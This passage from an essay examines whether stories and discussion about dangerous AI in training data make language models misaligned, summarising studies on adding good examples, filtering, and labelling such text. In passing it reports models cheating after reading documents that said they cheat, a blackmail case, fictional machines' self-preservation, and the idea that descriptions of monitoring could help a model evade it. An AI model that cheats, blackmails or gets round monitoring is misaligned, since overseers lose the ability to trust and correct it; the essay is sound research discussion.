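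Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini a group of questions about a machine told to make paperclips that could turn everyone on Earth into them. Gemini recognised that nobody would want this. They infer that an AI that misunderstands people as badly as the paperclip machine does is unlikely to become broadly powerful. But the scores measure only what Gemini recognises as right, and a model can understand what people want and still do something else, as Williamson's humanoids do.

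As a rough check on what fiction teaches, the same project used a language model to classify the reasons machines made bad decisions in 783 of the works. The model most often chose misinterpreted instructions (14.8%) and calculations that sacrifice some people for others (14.6%). Self-preservation, which Anthropic's statement emphasises, accounted for only 5.1%. These counts can underestimate the influence of a few famous machines, since people have written about Skynet far more often than about most robots.

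### Filter, add or write as before

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, published before either training study appeared, responds to people who said that the project's *AI 2027* scenario could bring about what it described. It argues that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant its makers wanted, not like the Terminator. The piece cites an experiment in which documents saying that Claude often cheats made it cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

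A reader replied that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining whenever it meets a situation that post-training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues later explained the blackmail in much the same way. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries the problem could get worse once models regard themselves as superhuman, because people have written even darker things about superhuman AI than about ordinary assistants. *AI 2027* probably placed too much confidence in post-training.

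Their other main argument, that a single story is too small a share of the training text to matter, is stronger. A novella as long as *Friendship is Optimal* is about 65,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 8 million of the text in Tice's experiment. The added examples came to about 5.5 billion tokens, equal to about 85,000 such novellas. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because people summarise and discuss it, but an author who gives up on a frightening plot will hardly change what any model learns. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a discussion of Turner's essay, one participant makes the same point about self-censorship. Another thinks that owners of websites about AI risk should at least try to keep companies from collecting the text.

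The companies have far more control because they decide what goes into the training text and when. Anthropic's first set of stories was only about as long as 215 novellas, but it had a measurable effect because the researchers used it in a separate stage after pretraining. Tice and colleagues similarly found that good examples worked well when they came only at the end. Adding them lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, a small drop that a company in a race might still be reluctant to accept.

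Filtering adds little once a company has trained a model on good examples. A model trained with both chose the harmful action on 7% of the article questions after post-training, compared with 9% for good examples alone. A filter broad enough to catch most stories about dangerous AI also removes much harmless text. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, adds that a model can infer a bad character from clues that each look harmless, so checking documents one at a time may not be enough. A company could instead keep the stories and label them as examples of bad behaviour, as Turner has also proposed. The model might then learn to recognise similar unlabelled stories.

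Filtering makes more sense for text about how to avoid being caught. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told Transformer that models trained without descriptions of security measures would have to work out how to get round them, and would probably make mistakes that people could catch. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models may therefore be riskier training material than a novel about a robot uprising. Research transcripts that show a particular model misbehaving may also be riskier, because a later version with the same name could take them as descriptions of itself.

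Adding good stories is also dangerous, because somebody has to decide what counts as good. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also give a model the values of people with bad intentions. A dictator could fill the training text with stories about AI systems that loyally report his opponents.

Fiction writers who want to help can still write about machines capable of harm. In many of the good examples that worked in Tice's experiment, the AI considers the harmful action but decides against it, and the document gives the reason. A novelist could rewrite *A Friendly Face* with an assistant that notices the directors treating its suggestions as orders and tells them to hire somebody who can do the work without it.
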